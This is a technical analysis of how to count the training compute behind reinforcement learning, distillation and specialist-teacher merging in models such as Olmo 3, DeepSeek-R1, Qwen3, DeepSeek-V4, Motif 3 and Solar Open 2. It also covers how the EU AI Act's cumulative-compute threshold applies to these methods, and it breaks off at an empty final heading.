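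The checkpoints a developer releases determine how much an outsider can learn. Ai2's model card for *Olmo 3.1 32B Instruct* lists separate checkpoints for the base model, supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning. Subtracting the DPO weights from the final weights shows how much reinforcement learning changed each one. If the learning rate is also known, the largest change in any single weight gives a rough minimum for the number of steps.

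Many developers release only the base model and the finished one. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six open base models with their post-trained versions, but could track the changes stage by stage only for OLMo 2, Olmo 3 and Apertus. When only the first and last checkpoints are available, the larger changes made by supervised fine-tuning can hide the smaller ones made by reinforcement learning.

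A model's behaviour is even weaker evidence. A model can produce long reasoning without having gone through reinforcement learning. Olmo 3 Think was already writing answers of up to 32,000 tokens after supervised fine-tuning and DPO, and a student model can also learn to reason at length from a teacher's text.

Even a long additional run can be hard to detect from a model's behaviour. The research group AIML-TUDA trained the finished 7B model for another 1,850 steps on the same prompts. If the batches and rollouts were the same size as Ai2's, this took about 7.8 × 10^20 FLOP, more than Ai2's own run. AIML-TUDA's *Olmo 3.1 7B Think* reports better instruction following and safety, with reasoning "held steady". Someone who tested only reasoning could easily miss that the amount of reinforcement learning had more than doubled.

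## DeepSeek-R1's distilled models and the use of other companies' models as teachers

In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that it had trained largely by reinforcement learning. It also released six smaller distilled models, which it had made by fine-tuning models from Alibaba and Meta on text produced during R1's development. DeepSeek has since published enough detail to estimate how much compute the reinforcement learning and the distillation each used. Much less is known about cases where the teacher model belongs to another company, which is what American developers accused DeepSeek and others of in 2026.

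### How DeepSeek made R1

R1 starts from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a mixture-of-experts model with 37 billion active parameters. DeepSeek trained the base model on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the company's paper, describes two reasoning models built on that base. For the first, R1-Zero, DeepSeek applied reinforcement learning directly to V3-Base without showing it any worked examples. The model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, but its answers were hard to read and mixed Chinese with English. To make R1, DeepSeek went back to V3-Base and took four steps:

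1. It collected correct, readable answers from R1-Zero, had DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them, and fine-tuned V3-Base on a few thousand of the results.
2. It trained this model further with reinforcement learning.
3. It had the resulting checkpoint answer many problems several times each and kept about 600,000 correct answers. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, mostly from V3's own fine-tuning pipeline, and fine-tuned V3-Base on the whole set.
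4. It ran a second phase of reinforcement learning, lasting 1,700 steps.

Because the third step starts again from V3-Base, R1's weights contain none of the updates from R1-Zero or from the first two steps. R1 learned from those earlier models only through text they generated, so it is a student too. A strict weight-update count would therefore leave out most of the reinforcement learning behind R1.

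The supplement to the version published in *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (2025), lists 101,000 Nvidia H800 chip-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating the fine-tuning data and 41,000 for training R1. At $2 an hour, the total of 147,000 chip-hours comes to $294,000, more than two thirds of it for R1-Zero. Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper* adds that the base model had cost about $6 million.

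The total excludes trial runs on a 30-billion-parameter model, which used different chips. It also doesn't seem to cover approaches that DeepSeek tried and dropped, such as an AlphaGo-style search over possible reasoning steps. A count of the whole project's compute would include both.

### An estimate with two large errors

Before DeepSeek published these figures, Epoch AI's *What went into training DeepSeek R1* estimated that the reinforcement learning for R1-Zero took 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP and cost about $1 million. DeepSeek hadn't disclosed its batch size, so Epoch AI assumed the one from the company's earlier work, 1,024 questions per step with 64 attempts at each. Epoch AI called the batch size the biggest source of uncertainty in the calculation.

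DeepSeek actually used 32 questions per step and 16 attempts at each. Over 10,400 steps, that makes 5.3 million rollouts, about a hundredth of Epoch AI's figure. With Epoch AI's average of 4,000 tokens per rollout, and the same 8 FLOP per parameter per token as for Olmo 3, the run took:

8 × 37 billion × 5.3 million × 4,000 = 6.3 × 10^21 FLOP

That is 0.2% of the compute used to pretrain V3-Base. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* had put it at about 20%. (Even 5.3 million may be too high. DeepSeek describes the run as 1.6 passes over the data, which would require about 208,000 questions, but the supplement lists only about 80,000 reasoning questions.)

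The dollar estimate was only five times too high, because a second error offset most of the first. Epoch AI assumed that reinforcement learning would reach about the same utilisation as V3's pretraining, which it estimated at 23%. The reported chip-hours imply utilisation of a little over 1%, or about 2% if the rollouts averaged 8,000 tokens. Olmo 3's runs were similarly inefficient.

The same problem may affect other estimates. Epoch AI converts the 140,000 H100-hours of reinforcement learning for NVIDIA's Llama-Nemotron Ultra into about 10^23 FLOP, which implies 20% utilisation. At R1-Zero's rate, those hours would amount to less than a tenth as much compute. In April 2026, Epoch AI still gave 4 × 10^24 FLOP for R1 as a whole, which looks like V3's pretraining plus the old estimate. The published settings give a total close to 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

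### The six students

Four of the students are Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. The other two are Llama models from Meta, with 8 and 70 billion. DeepSeek trained them without reinforcement learning, fine-tuning each one for two or three passes over 804,745 examples averaging 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens per pass.

DeepSeek describes these examples as R1's output, but they are the same set it used in the third step above, before R1 existed. The teacher was mostly the checkpoint from the first phase of reinforcement learning, which also supplied training data for R1 itself. The students learned from text alone. Epoch AI's April 2026 article says they had access to the teacher's probabilities, but the supplement mentions only ordinary fine-tuning.

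The table gives the compute behind the 32-billion-parameter student, assuming that Alibaba trained the base model on 18 trillion tokens, the figure Chenebaux lists for the smallest Qwen2.5 model.

| Computation | Arithmetic | FLOP |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Student's base model | 6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion | 3.5 × 10^24 |
| Fine-tuning, two or three passes | 6 × 32 billion × 4.3 billion × 2 or 3 | 1.7–2.5 × 10^21 |
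| Writing the examples that DeepSeek kept | 2 × 37 billion × 4.3 billion | 3.2 × 10^20 |
| Reinforcement learning for R1-Zero and R1 | 6.3 × 10^21, scaled up by chip-hours | 9 × 10^21 |
| Teacher's base model | 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion | 3.3 × 10^24 |

DeepSeek doesn't report how many answers it discarded, but the 5,000 GPU-hours it spent creating data put a rough limit on the compute used to generate them. Even at 12% utilisation, which Hugging Face's generator reached on FinePhrase, those hours come to about 2 × 10^21 FLOP. Adding generation to the compute for weight updates therefore leaves the total almost unchanged, at 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP.

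A lineage count gives 6.8 × 10^24, about twice as much. This multiple is small compared with Maverick's because the student has nearly as many active parameters as its teacher and was trained on more tokens. For the 1.5-billion-parameter student, the multiple is about 21, not counting any extra mathematics training Alibaba gave its base model. For the largest student it is about 1.5, because Epoch AI estimates that Llama 3 70B took around twice as much training compute as V3. The teacher's training took the same compute in all three cases, so the multiple mostly depends on how much compute Alibaba or Meta had already used to train the base model.

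### Distillation against reinforcement learning

DeepSeek also tested whether a student could have reached the same level without a teacher. It ran more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning on the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 base model, with the same batch size as for R1-Zero. This model scored 47.0% on AIME 2024, 55.0% on GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and 40.2% on LiveCodeBench (programming). The distilled model scored 72.6%, 62.1% and 57.2%.

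The supplement gives no chip-hours for this comparison. If the rollouts averaged 4,000 tokens, as assumed for R1-Zero, the reinforcement learning took about 5.2 × 10^21 FLOP, only two or three times as much as fine-tuning. The difference in chip time was probably far greater. At R1-Zero's rate, the reinforcement learning would have needed about 84,000 chip-hours, compared with fewer than 2,000 for fine-tuning at 40% utilisation.

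Counting the teacher's reasoning training changes the ranking by FLOP. Distillation then takes at least 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, twice as much as reinforcement learning. Also counting the teacher's base model raises the total for distillation to more than 600 times that of reinforcement learning.

Alibaba ran a similar comparison on an 8-billion-parameter model and did publish the chip time. According to *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), both runs started from the same checkpoint and used only mathematics and programming problems. One continued with reinforcement learning and the other with on-policy distillation from a larger Qwen3 model.

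| | Starting checkpoint | After reinforcement learning | After on-policy distillation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AIME 2024 | 55.0 | 67.6 | 74.4 |
| AIME 2025 | 42.8 | 55.5 | 65.5 |
| LiveCodeBench | 42.0 | 52.9 | 60.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 55.6 | 61.3 | 63.3 |
| GPU-hours | – | 17,920 | 1,800 |

Distillation gave better scores than reinforcement learning with a tenth of the GPU-hours. Alibaba doesn't say whether the 1,800 GPU-hours for distillation include the teacher's scoring. The teacher was either Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-235B-A22B. Qwen3-32B would need about as many FLOP to score each token as the student needs to generate it and train on it. Doubling the GPU-hours to include that scoring would still leave distillation at a fifth of the total for reinforcement learning.

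Alibaba also argues that distillation widens the range of problems the student can solve, because the share solved at least once in 64 attempts rose on both AIME tests after distillation but not after reinforcement learning. But each test has 30 problems, so the increases, from 90.0% to 93.3% and from 83.3% to 86.7%, amount to one more problem solved per test.

This experiment shows what a second round of teaching adds for a developer that already owns the teacher. It doesn't compare a student with a self-taught model, because the shared starting checkpoint had already been trained on text from a larger model. If Alibaba trained Qwen3-32B on the full 36 trillion tokens, pretraining took 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP, or about 4.8 million H100-hours at 40% utilisation. Alibaba would need to distil about 300 students, saving about 16,000 GPU-hours on each, to offset that compute. It distilled six, but it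 wanted the large model regardless of distillation.

Both comparisons fit the condition that the Apple researchers found for pretraining. A student gets much of the teacher's ability for very little extra compute if the teacher already exists. Larger students get more of that ability: R1 scored 79.8% on AIME 2024, compared with 72.6% for the 32-billion-parameter student and 28.9% for the 1.5-billion-parameter student.

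### Teachers that belong to someone else

A developer can also use a teacher that another company paid to train. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models to improve their own models, in breach of its terms of service. The same month, according to the law and policy forum Just Security, OpenAI told a US House committee that DeepSeek employees had systematically harvested outputs from OpenAI's models.

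Anthropic's figures come from its own records, and it competes with all three companies. It doesn't object to distillation itself, and notes that developers routinely distil their own models. In a response published in Interconnects, *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, Nathan Lambert argues that what people now call distillation is better described as synthetic data. Under either name, the developer of the student model doesn't know the teacher's size.

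Anthropic gives the number of exchanges but not their length. Epoch AI, following a suggestion from Lambert, assumes 10,000 tokens per exchange. The table uses the same figure and 300 billion active parameters for Claude, a number chosen only for illustration. The last column compares the result with 4 × 10^25 FLOP, Epoch AI's speculative estimate for OpenAI's o1, used here as a stand-in for a frontier teacher.

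| Company | Exchanges | Assumed tokens | FLOP to generate them | Share of a frontier teacher's training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | 1.5 billion | 9 × 10^20 | 0.002% |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | 34 billion | 2.0 × 10^22 | 0.05% |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | 130 billion | 7.8 × 10^22 | 0.2% |

The unknown size of Claude matters less than it seems to, because for any teacher the share is:

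generation / teacher's training = tokens generated / (3 × tokens the teacher trained on)

The teacher's parameter count cancels out of the ratio. If the teacher trained on 20 trillion tokens, generating MiniMax's 130 billion tokens would take 0.2% of its training compute, whether it has 100 billion active parameters or a trillion. The length of the exchanges matters more, since every figure in the table would fall by a factor of ten if each exchange were 1,000 tokens long.

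Some of those tokens may not have been training text. Anthropic writes that some of DeepSeek's requests had Claude grade answers against a rubric, which would make Claude a reward model for reinforcement learning. Other such requests can produce tasks for a student model to practise on. A count of the tokens in the student's fine-tuning data would miss both uses.

A generation-inclusive count would hardly change for any of the three companies, because even 2.0 × 10^22 FLOP is under 1% of the compute used to train Moonshot's Kimi K2. In a lineage count, adding the 4 × 10^25 FLOP used to train a teacher would multiply the total for a student of Kimi K2's size by about 14.

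A lineage count would also add the same 4 × 10^25 FLOP for DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as for MiniMax's 13 million. Allocating that compute according to use avoids this, but makes DeepSeek's share negligible, because Claude also writes text for a great many paying customers. Neither result is a good measure of how much the student benefited.

### How much the borrowed text helps

Anthropic claims that the rapid progress of these companies depends "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models, but the number of exchanges can't establish that. The models distilled from R1 improved a great deal after training on 4.3 billion tokens, so even the 1.5 billion assumed for DeepSeek could matter for a narrow skill. However, those distilled models were much smaller than DeepSeek's main models, and most of their training examples were mathematics and code with answers that DeepSeek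 had checked.

Epoch AI relies partly on the same distilled models to estimate how much compute distillation saves overall. It estimates that a model trained without a teacher would need several times as much pretraining compute to match their scores on GPQA Diamond, and orders of magnitude more to match their scores on MATH. Because these estimates differ so much, Epoch AI distrusts both, and guesses that distillation reduces the compute needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities, though probably not tenfold. It adds that distilled models may do well on the benchmarks their developers targeted and worse elsewhere, and that a company still needs its own large-scale reinforcement learning to get reliable reasoning across many kinds of task.

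If that guess is right, a student's training compute understates its ability several-fold. This correction is far smaller than the 14-fold increase in the lineage count but far larger than the 1% added by counting generation.

### What a student reveals about its teacher

When a developer doesn't disclose a teacher model, outsiders sometimes look for traces of it in the student. The simplest trace is the name the student uses for itself. Soon after DeepSeek-V3's release, users noticed that its responses sometimes identified it as ChatGPT.

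V3 could have picked up the name from web pages, without DeepSeek deliberately training it on OpenAI's outputs. DeepSeek's supplement states that V3-Base trained only on web pages and e-books, with no deliberately added synthetic data, but that some of the pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. This statement covers pretraining but not V3's fine-tuning. A newer model that calls itself Claude could also have learned the name from the web, which now contains plenty of Claude's text. A model that gives the right name may still have been trained on another model's outputs, because developers commonly train models on questions about their own identity, as DeepSeek did for R1, and that can overwrite a borrowed name.

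Statistical tests compare writing style instead. One method, slop forensics, finds the words and phrases that each model uses unusually often, then groups models with similar habits into a kind of family tree. Epoch AI notes that one such tree could suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to Gemini's. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this, and has also heard suggestions that Anthropic's models trained on DeepSeek's text. Similar habits could mean that either model learned from the other, or that both learned from a third model or the same web pages.

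A teacher can also pass on traits through text unrelated to them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on the lists came to prefer owls too. This effect could in principle reveal a hidden teacher, but it mostly vanished when the teacher and student had different base models. It would therefore be of little use for detecting Claude's influence on a model that DeepSeek or MiniMax had built from its own base model.

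Even a perfect test of this kind would identify only the teacher. It couldn't distinguish a student that trained on 1 billion of the teacher's tokens from one that trained on 100 billion, if both picked up the same habits. It also couldn't reveal the answers the developer discarded, the grading that never became training text, or the compute used to train the teacher.

Identifying the teacher is also getting harder. Lambert points out in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that open-weight models are now good enough to serve as teachers, so a developer may not need Claude or GPT. If one of those open models was trained on Claude's outputs, models distilled from it could show traces of Claude even though their developers never used Claude.

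No single company has all the records needed to calculate how much compute went into generating a student model's training data with Claude. Anthropic knows Claude's size and how many tokens it generated for each account, but not which of those tokens anyone trained on. The student's developer knows which tokens it kept, but not Claude's size.

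## DeepSeek-V4 and Motif 3: specialist teachers merged into one model

A developer that trains its own teachers has all the records needed to count their compute, though it doesn't have to publish those records. In 2026 several developers trained a set of teachers for a single model. Each teacher starts as a copy of the model and specialises in one domain, and the final model then learns from all of them. DeepSeek (2026) describes this method for DeepSeek-V4. The Korean companies Motif Technologies and Upstage used versions of it, which they describe in *Motif 3* (2026) and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026).

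| | DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Motif 3 | Solar Open 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Active parameters | 49 billion | 13.2 billion | 15 billion |
| Pretraining tokens | 33 trillion | 12.5 trillion | about 12 trillion |
| Pretraining by 6ND (FLOP) | 9.7 × 10^24 | 9.9 × 10^23 | 1.1 × 10^24 |
| Specialist teachers | more than ten | seven | twelve |

The pretraining figures leave out the compute used to write synthetic text. About 70% of Motif 3's corpus comes from NVIDIA's published datasets, which include text written by other models. Upstage's main 10-trillion-token mixture is 60% synthetic. If a model with 30 billion active parameters wrote those 6 trillion synthetic tokens, it used 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP, a third of the compute used to pretrain Solar Open 2.

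### The recipe

The details vary, but all three companies follow the same steps:

1. Copy one checkpoint several times. DeepSeek copies the pretrained base model. Motif Technologies copies a model that it has already fine-tuned on general instructions.
2. Train each copy in its own domain, such as mathematics, programming or tool use. This is mostly reinforcement learning, often after some fine-tuning on examples from the domain.
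3. Train the final model by on-policy distillation, with the specialist for each prompt's domain as the teacher.

Motif Technologies trained on the domains separately because their graders run at different speeds and their rewards vary by different amounts. Training one model on all of them at once would make unrelated problems affect one another.

In the third step, training minimises this quantity at each position in the student's answer:

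L = Σ_i w_i × Σ_x P_S(x) × log(P_S(x) / P_i(x))

Here x runs over the possible next tokens, P_S is the student's probability for each token, P_i is teacher i's probability for it, and w_i is the weight the developer gives that teacher. The inner sum is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the student's and the teacher's probabilities match. It is called "reverse" because it weights each token by the student's probability, whereas Gemma's loss uses the teacher's.

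Choosing reverse KL affects which mistakes are penalized most. Suppose there are two possible next tokens. If the student splits its probability evenly while the teacher gives the first token 99%, the divergence is 1.61. If the student gives the first token 99% while the teacher splits evenly, it is 0.64. Training therefore mainly discourages tokens to which the teacher gives low probability, and it penalizes the student less for dropping some of the teacher's alternatives. Zhang (2026), in *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation*, says reverse KL suits this kind of training because it averages over text that the student generates.

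DeepSeek and Upstage compute the sum over the full vocabulary. Motif Technologies uses only the token the student generated. Training makes that token more likely if the teacher gave it a higher probability than the student did, and less likely otherwise. DeepSeek rejected this shortcut because it makes the updates noisy and often destabilises training.

### What each step costs

Copying a checkpoint takes no FLOP. For a model with N active parameters, reinforcement learning takes 8N per rollout token if every rollout goes into an update, as it did for Olmo 3. Distillation takes 10N, because the specialist, which is normally the same size as the student, adds 2N for scoring. With K specialists that each train on R tokens, and a student that distils on D tokens, the total is:

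C = K × 8N × R + 10N × D

If there are ten specialists and R equals D, training the specialists takes eight times as much compute as the distillation. The ratio may be higher in practice, because reinforcement learning needs several attempts at each prompt, while distillation gets a signal from every token of a single attempt. Motif Technologies and Upstage both distil with one attempt per prompt.

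The formula leaves out several uses of compute in training specialists. When a program can't check an answer, DeepSeek has the model being trained grade it, which requires generating more tokens. To score office documents, Motif Technologies has a judge model compare each one with a reference twice, swapping the order to reduce bias. Upstage drops rollouts in which too few tokens came from a recent version of the weights. It also drops a whole group of attempts if software failures spoiled at least half of them.

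As with Gemma 3, the number of token probabilities that the student learns from hardly affects the teacher's computation. Matching the full vocabulary is difficult because the probabilities take up so much memory. Solar Open 2 has a vocabulary of 196,608 tokens, so Upstage instead stores the 4,096 numbers that enter the teacher's final layer at each position and rebuilds the probabilities from them. DeepSeek does much the same and calls the extra computation negligible.

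### DeepSeek-V4

DeepSeek released two V4 models. V4-Pro has 49 billion active parameters out of 1.6 trillion, and V4-Flash has 13 billion out of 284 billion. The 6ND rule gives:

- V4-Pro: 6 × 49 billion × 33 trillion = 9.7 × 10^24 FLOP
- V4-Flash: 6 × 13 billion × 32 trillion = 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP

V4-Pro's compute figure is nearly three times DeepSeek-V3's and just under the EU's 10^25 threshold. It omits the part of attention compute that grows with text length, which may matter more than usual because DeepSeek extended the training texts from 4,000 tokens to a million.

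DeepSeek distilled more than ten specialists into one student. It trained separate specialists for its quick, high-effort and maximum-effort modes, so some differ in how long they reason as well as in their domain. The distillation replaced a stage in V3.2's training that applied reinforcement learning to a mixture of tasks. DeepSeek says distillation largely avoids the performance losses that come with mixed reinforcement learning or with merging weights, but gives no figures.

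DeepSeek doesn't disclose V4's post-training compute either, or any GPU-hours, step counts or rollout counts for it. The best available guide is V3.2, for which DeepSeek reported a post-training budget of more than 10% of the pretraining cost. If V4-Pro's budget was 10% of its pretraining cost, and post-training used the hardware as efficiently as pretraining, post-training would have taken 9.7 × 10^23 FLOP. It would have taken about 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP if utilisation was 3% in post-training, as in Olmo 3's 32B run, and 23% in pretraining, as Epoch AI estimated for V3.

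It also isn't clear whether V4-Flash had specialists of its own size. If V4-Pro's specialists taught it, scoring the answers would have taken 98 billion FLOP per token, almost as much as the 104 billion for writing them and training on them. V4-Flash would then also depend on V4-Pro's pretraining, which took nearly four times as much compute as V4-Flash's.

### Motif 3

Motif Technologies is more open about how it trained its specialists. It used reinforcement learning for six of them:

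- Tool use, with up to 100 turns and an hour per attempt
- Professional work, such as spreadsheets and slide decks
- Reasoning over long documents, and declining to answer when the evidence is too weak
- Mathematics
- Code and science
- Chat

The seventh, for software engineering, learned by supervised fine-tuning on model-written solutions that passed the relevant tests. Motif Technologies also fine-tuned a preliminary model to find weaknesses and guide the production of training data. The company then restarted from the pretrained checkpoint, so the preliminary model's updates aren't in Motif 3 either.

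Motif Technologies plots the six specialists' mean reward against cumulative reinforcement learning compute. The caption and accompanying text don't give a total in FLOP or GPU-hours, or state whether the measure includes generating rollouts. The curves can show whether a specialist was still improving, but their heights aren't comparable because the reward scales differ. For example, a chat answer can earn 1.5, while a terminal task earns 0 or 1. The plot also excludes the software-engineering specialist, the final distillation, and the four to eight attempts at each candidate prompt that Motif Technologies used to filter out prompts that were too easy or too hard.

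The published settings do allow an upper limit for each training step. The largest batch contains 1,152 rollouts, and the longest rollouts run to 192K tokens (about 197,000):

8 × 13.2 billion × 1,152 × 197,000 = 2.4 × 10^19 FLOP

A specialist would need more than 400 steps of this size to reach 1% of the pretraining compute. Actual steps were probably much smaller, since few rollouts reach the maximum length and the largest batch may not have been used with the longest rollouts. The upper limit for a distillation step, with 512 answers of at most 163,840 tokens each, is 1.1 × 10^19 FLOP. Motif Technologies doesn't give the number of steps for either stage, so these limits can't be turned into totals.

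### Adding more teachers

Upstage trained twelve specialist teachers for Solar Open 2. Three cover reasoning, five cover agents and tools, and four cover preferences and alignment, including safety. Each prompt goes to exactly one teacher, so the total scoring compute depends on how much text the student generates, not on the number of teachers.

The table shows what this means for a model of Solar Open 2's size if each specialist trains on 10 billion tokens, close to the figure for Olmo 3's first reinforcement learning runs, and the student generates 10 billion tokens during distillation. Both numbers are assumptions, since Upstage hasn't published either.

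| Specialists | Training the specialists (FLOP) | Scoring the student's text (FLOP) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.2 × 10^21 | 3.0 × 10^20 |
| 6 | 7.2 × 10^21 | 3.0 × 10^20 |
| 12 | 1.4 × 10^22 | 3.0 × 10^20 |

Chip time can still rise a little with the number of teachers. Twelve 250-billion-parameter models won't fit in GPU memory together, so Upstage loads one at a time and groups prompts by teacher to reduce the number of swaps.

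DeepSeek probably has only one teacher score each token, as Upstage does. It writes that the student learns from the specialist relevant to the task, and it sorts training examples by teacher. However, its published formula adds up the divergence from every teacher. Taken literally, this would mean that every teacher scores every token, and with eleven teachers distillation would take 30N per token instead of 10N.

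### Distillation compared with other ways of merging

Averaging the weights of specialists takes less compute than any other way of combining them. For seven 35-billion-parameter models, it takes about 2.5 × 10^11 additions, roughly as many operations as a model with 3 billion active parameters performs to process 40 input tokens.

Liang, Qu and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese video company Kuaishou, compared averaging with distillation in *Branch and Consolidate* (2026). They measured recovery, the share of the specialists' average improvement over the starting model that the merged model keeps. One test used six specialists built from a model with 35 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active, and the other used five built from a 4-billion-parameter model.

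| Method | 35B model | 4B model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Averaging the weights | 24.1% | 26.1% |
| TIES, the best weight-merging method tested | 42.3% | – |
| Plain multi-teacher distillation | 30.0% | 71.0% |
| IM-MOPD, the best earlier distillation method | 79.8% | 94.1% |
| Liang and colleagues' full recipe | 97.0% | 97.5% |

Distillation doesn't always beat merging weights, since plain distillation did worse than TIES on the larger model. The full recipe also relies on weight merging, because its student starts as an average of the original model and all the specialists. Recovery after the main distillation stage fell from 91.3% to 71.4% without that starting point, and to 72.6% when distillation used only the sampled token, as Motif Technologies does.

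The percentages make the differences on the larger model look bigger than they are, because its specialists improved the average score by only 3.6 points, from 70.1 to 73.7. Most of the benchmarks are also internal to the company. The 4-billion-parameter test is more convincing, since the specialists gained 27 points on public benchmarks. Liang and colleagues also chose specialists that had moved far from the starting model. In earlier work they cite, specialists trained only by reinforcement learning stayed closer to the starting model, and simple weight merging recovered most of the gains.

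Merging the six specialists took 585 H100-hours, about a fiftieth of what Ai2 used for its first reinforcement learning run on Olmo 3 32B. That excludes the compute used to train the specialists, which the paper doesn't report.

The main alternative to training specialists is joint reinforcement learning, which trains one model on all the tasks together. *On the Generalization Limitation of On-Policy Distillation for Post-RL Consolidation* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared it with distilling specialists into one model, using Qwen3-8B and four combinations of three mathematics datasets. Both methods raised the average score on tests similar to the training data. On harder competition problems, scores fell below their level before training, by 11.2 points with distillation and 15.7 with joint reinforcement learning.

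This only weakly supports DeepSeek's preference for distillation, because the model is small and the training data narrow. Wang and colleagues also decided which tests counted as "similar" partly by whether the specialists kept at least 97% of the original model's score, so the remaining tests show a decline partly because of how they were grouped. This affects the comparison between the methods less, because both were evaluated on the same tests.

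### Reinforcement learning in unreleased weights

With twelve specialists and the token counts assumed for Solar Open 2, training the specialists and distilling them takes 1.6 × 10^22 FLOP in total. Only 9 × 10^20 of that, about 6%, is spent updating the released model. The rest is spent generating text, scoring it, and updating specialists that stay with the developer. Upstage also ran reinforcement learning across several domains before it made the copies, and those updates carry over to the released model. Motif 3's student started from a fine-tuned model and learned only by distillation, so its released weights include no reinforcement learning updates.

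Joint reinforcement learning on the same rollouts would also take 8N per token, but all of its updates would go into the released model. Splitting the work among specialists therefore lowers a weight-update count without reducing the compute used. DeepSeek-R1 had a similar gap because its weights contain none of R1-Zero's updates, and the 2026 recipe makes that gap a standard part of training.

A generation-inclusive count adds the compute used to generate the student's answers and score them with the teachers, which comes to 6 × 10^20 FLOP in this example. It leaves out the teachers' training, because the rollouts generated there were used to improve the teachers themselves. Only a count that includes the teachers' training covers the remaining 1.4 × 10^22 FLOP.

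But a simple lineage count greatly overstates the compute here, because each specialist's full training compute includes the pretraining it shares with the student. With eleven specialists, it would count V4-Pro's pretraining twelve times, for a total of more than 10^26 FLOP. A better method counts the shared pretraining once, then adds the compute used to train each specialist after the copies separated. The correction is then modest. The twelve specialists in the example add about 1.3% to Solar Open 2's pretraining compute, or 13% if each trained on ten times as many tokens.

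The case for counting the compute used to train these teachers is stronger than for Behemoth or Claude, because specialists that exist only to teach one model have no other use to which some of that compute could be assigned.

The merging method can also change a weight-update count. If a developer averages the specialists' weights, as Liang and colleagues do before distilling, the specialists' updates become part of the released model, and there is a good argument for counting them all. If the developer instead distils the same specialists into a student that starts from different weights, none of their updates count. A rule that covers only one of these methods would treat nearly identical projects differently, so the European Union's guidance on parent models and merged weights matters for this recipe.

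## The European Union's rules for cumulative training compute

Under the European Union's AI Act, a developer's legal duties can depend on whether the compute behind its teachers, rollouts and synthetic text counts as training compute. Article 51(2) presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has "high-impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider (whoever develops the model and puts it on the market) must notify the European Commission within two weeks. It must also evaluate the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and keep it secure.

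The threshold applies to the "cumulative amount of computation" used for training. Recital 111, in the Act's explanatory preamble, says this covers activities "intended to enhance the capabilities of the model prior to deployment", such as pretraining, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Counting only the compute used to update the model's weights is therefore too narrow, but the recital does not specify how to treat teacher models, discarded text or reinforcement learning.

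A provider whose model is above the threshold can argue that the model isn't among the most advanced, but the provider has to supply the evidence. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold if its capabilities or impact are equivalent.

### What the expert study recommended

The Commission's Joint Research Centre commissioned outside experts to work out what "cumulative" should mean. Erben and colleagues recommend counting everything that directly contributes to updates of the final model's parameters, unless there is a clear reason to exclude it. They prefer this default to a list of techniques because training methods change faster than regulators can revise a list. For doubtful cases they ask two questions:

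1. Does the computation directly update the final model's parameters?
2. Does it create inputs that are specific to this model and depend on its current state?

If the answer to either is yes, the computation counts. Rollouts meet the second test when the model learns from its own latest attempts.

If a teacher is frozen, meaning its weights stay fixed while the student learns, Erben and colleagues would count its inference but not its training. Inference counts because the teacher's probabilities are part of the student's training signal. They leave out training because they see no reliable way to measure how much of the teacher's training compute turns into better data for the student, or to convert an improvement in the student back into FLOP. The capacity gap supports this argument, since a teacher trained with more compute can produce a worse student. If two models improve each other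 during training, however, Erben and colleagues would count the training of both.

The second question doesn't work for every frozen teacher. The teacher's scores depend on the student's state in on-policy distillation, but in ordinary logit distillation the teacher's probabilities don't, and a developer can reuse them for other students. The answer to both questions is therefore no for ordinary logit distillation, yet Erben and colleagues list it among the things to count.

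Erben and colleagues would leave out reusable synthetic text altogether, including the compute used to write it. A developer can store such text and train many models on it, which makes it more like a human-written dataset than a step in training one model. It is also hard to audit, because an inspector may not be able to tell which parts of a dataset a model wrote, or how many candidates the developer generated for each one it kept. They acknowledge that this recommendation conflicts with Recital 111, which names synthetic data generation.

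The experts also propose a significance rule, under which a provider wouldn't have to track minor operations in detail if together they took less than 20% of total training compute, unless the regulator asked about them. They base the 20% threshold on measurement error. The average gap between estimates from the hardware method and 6ND puts each about 18% from their geometric mean, which the experts round up to 20%.

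Near the threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a 20% difference in the compute counted can change whether a model exceeds it. If pretraining took 9 × 10^24 FLOP and rollouts took 2 × 10^24, the total would be 1.1 × 10^25. The rollouts are 18% of that, so a provider could leave them out and stay below the threshold.

The regulator's power to ask about minor operations matters because a small amount of compute can change what a model can do. The study estimates that preference training for Tülu 405B, an earlier Ai2 model, took about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, around a hundred-thousandth of the compute used to train the original model. The preference training raised the average benchmark score from 58.2 to 61.2.

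### What the Commission decided

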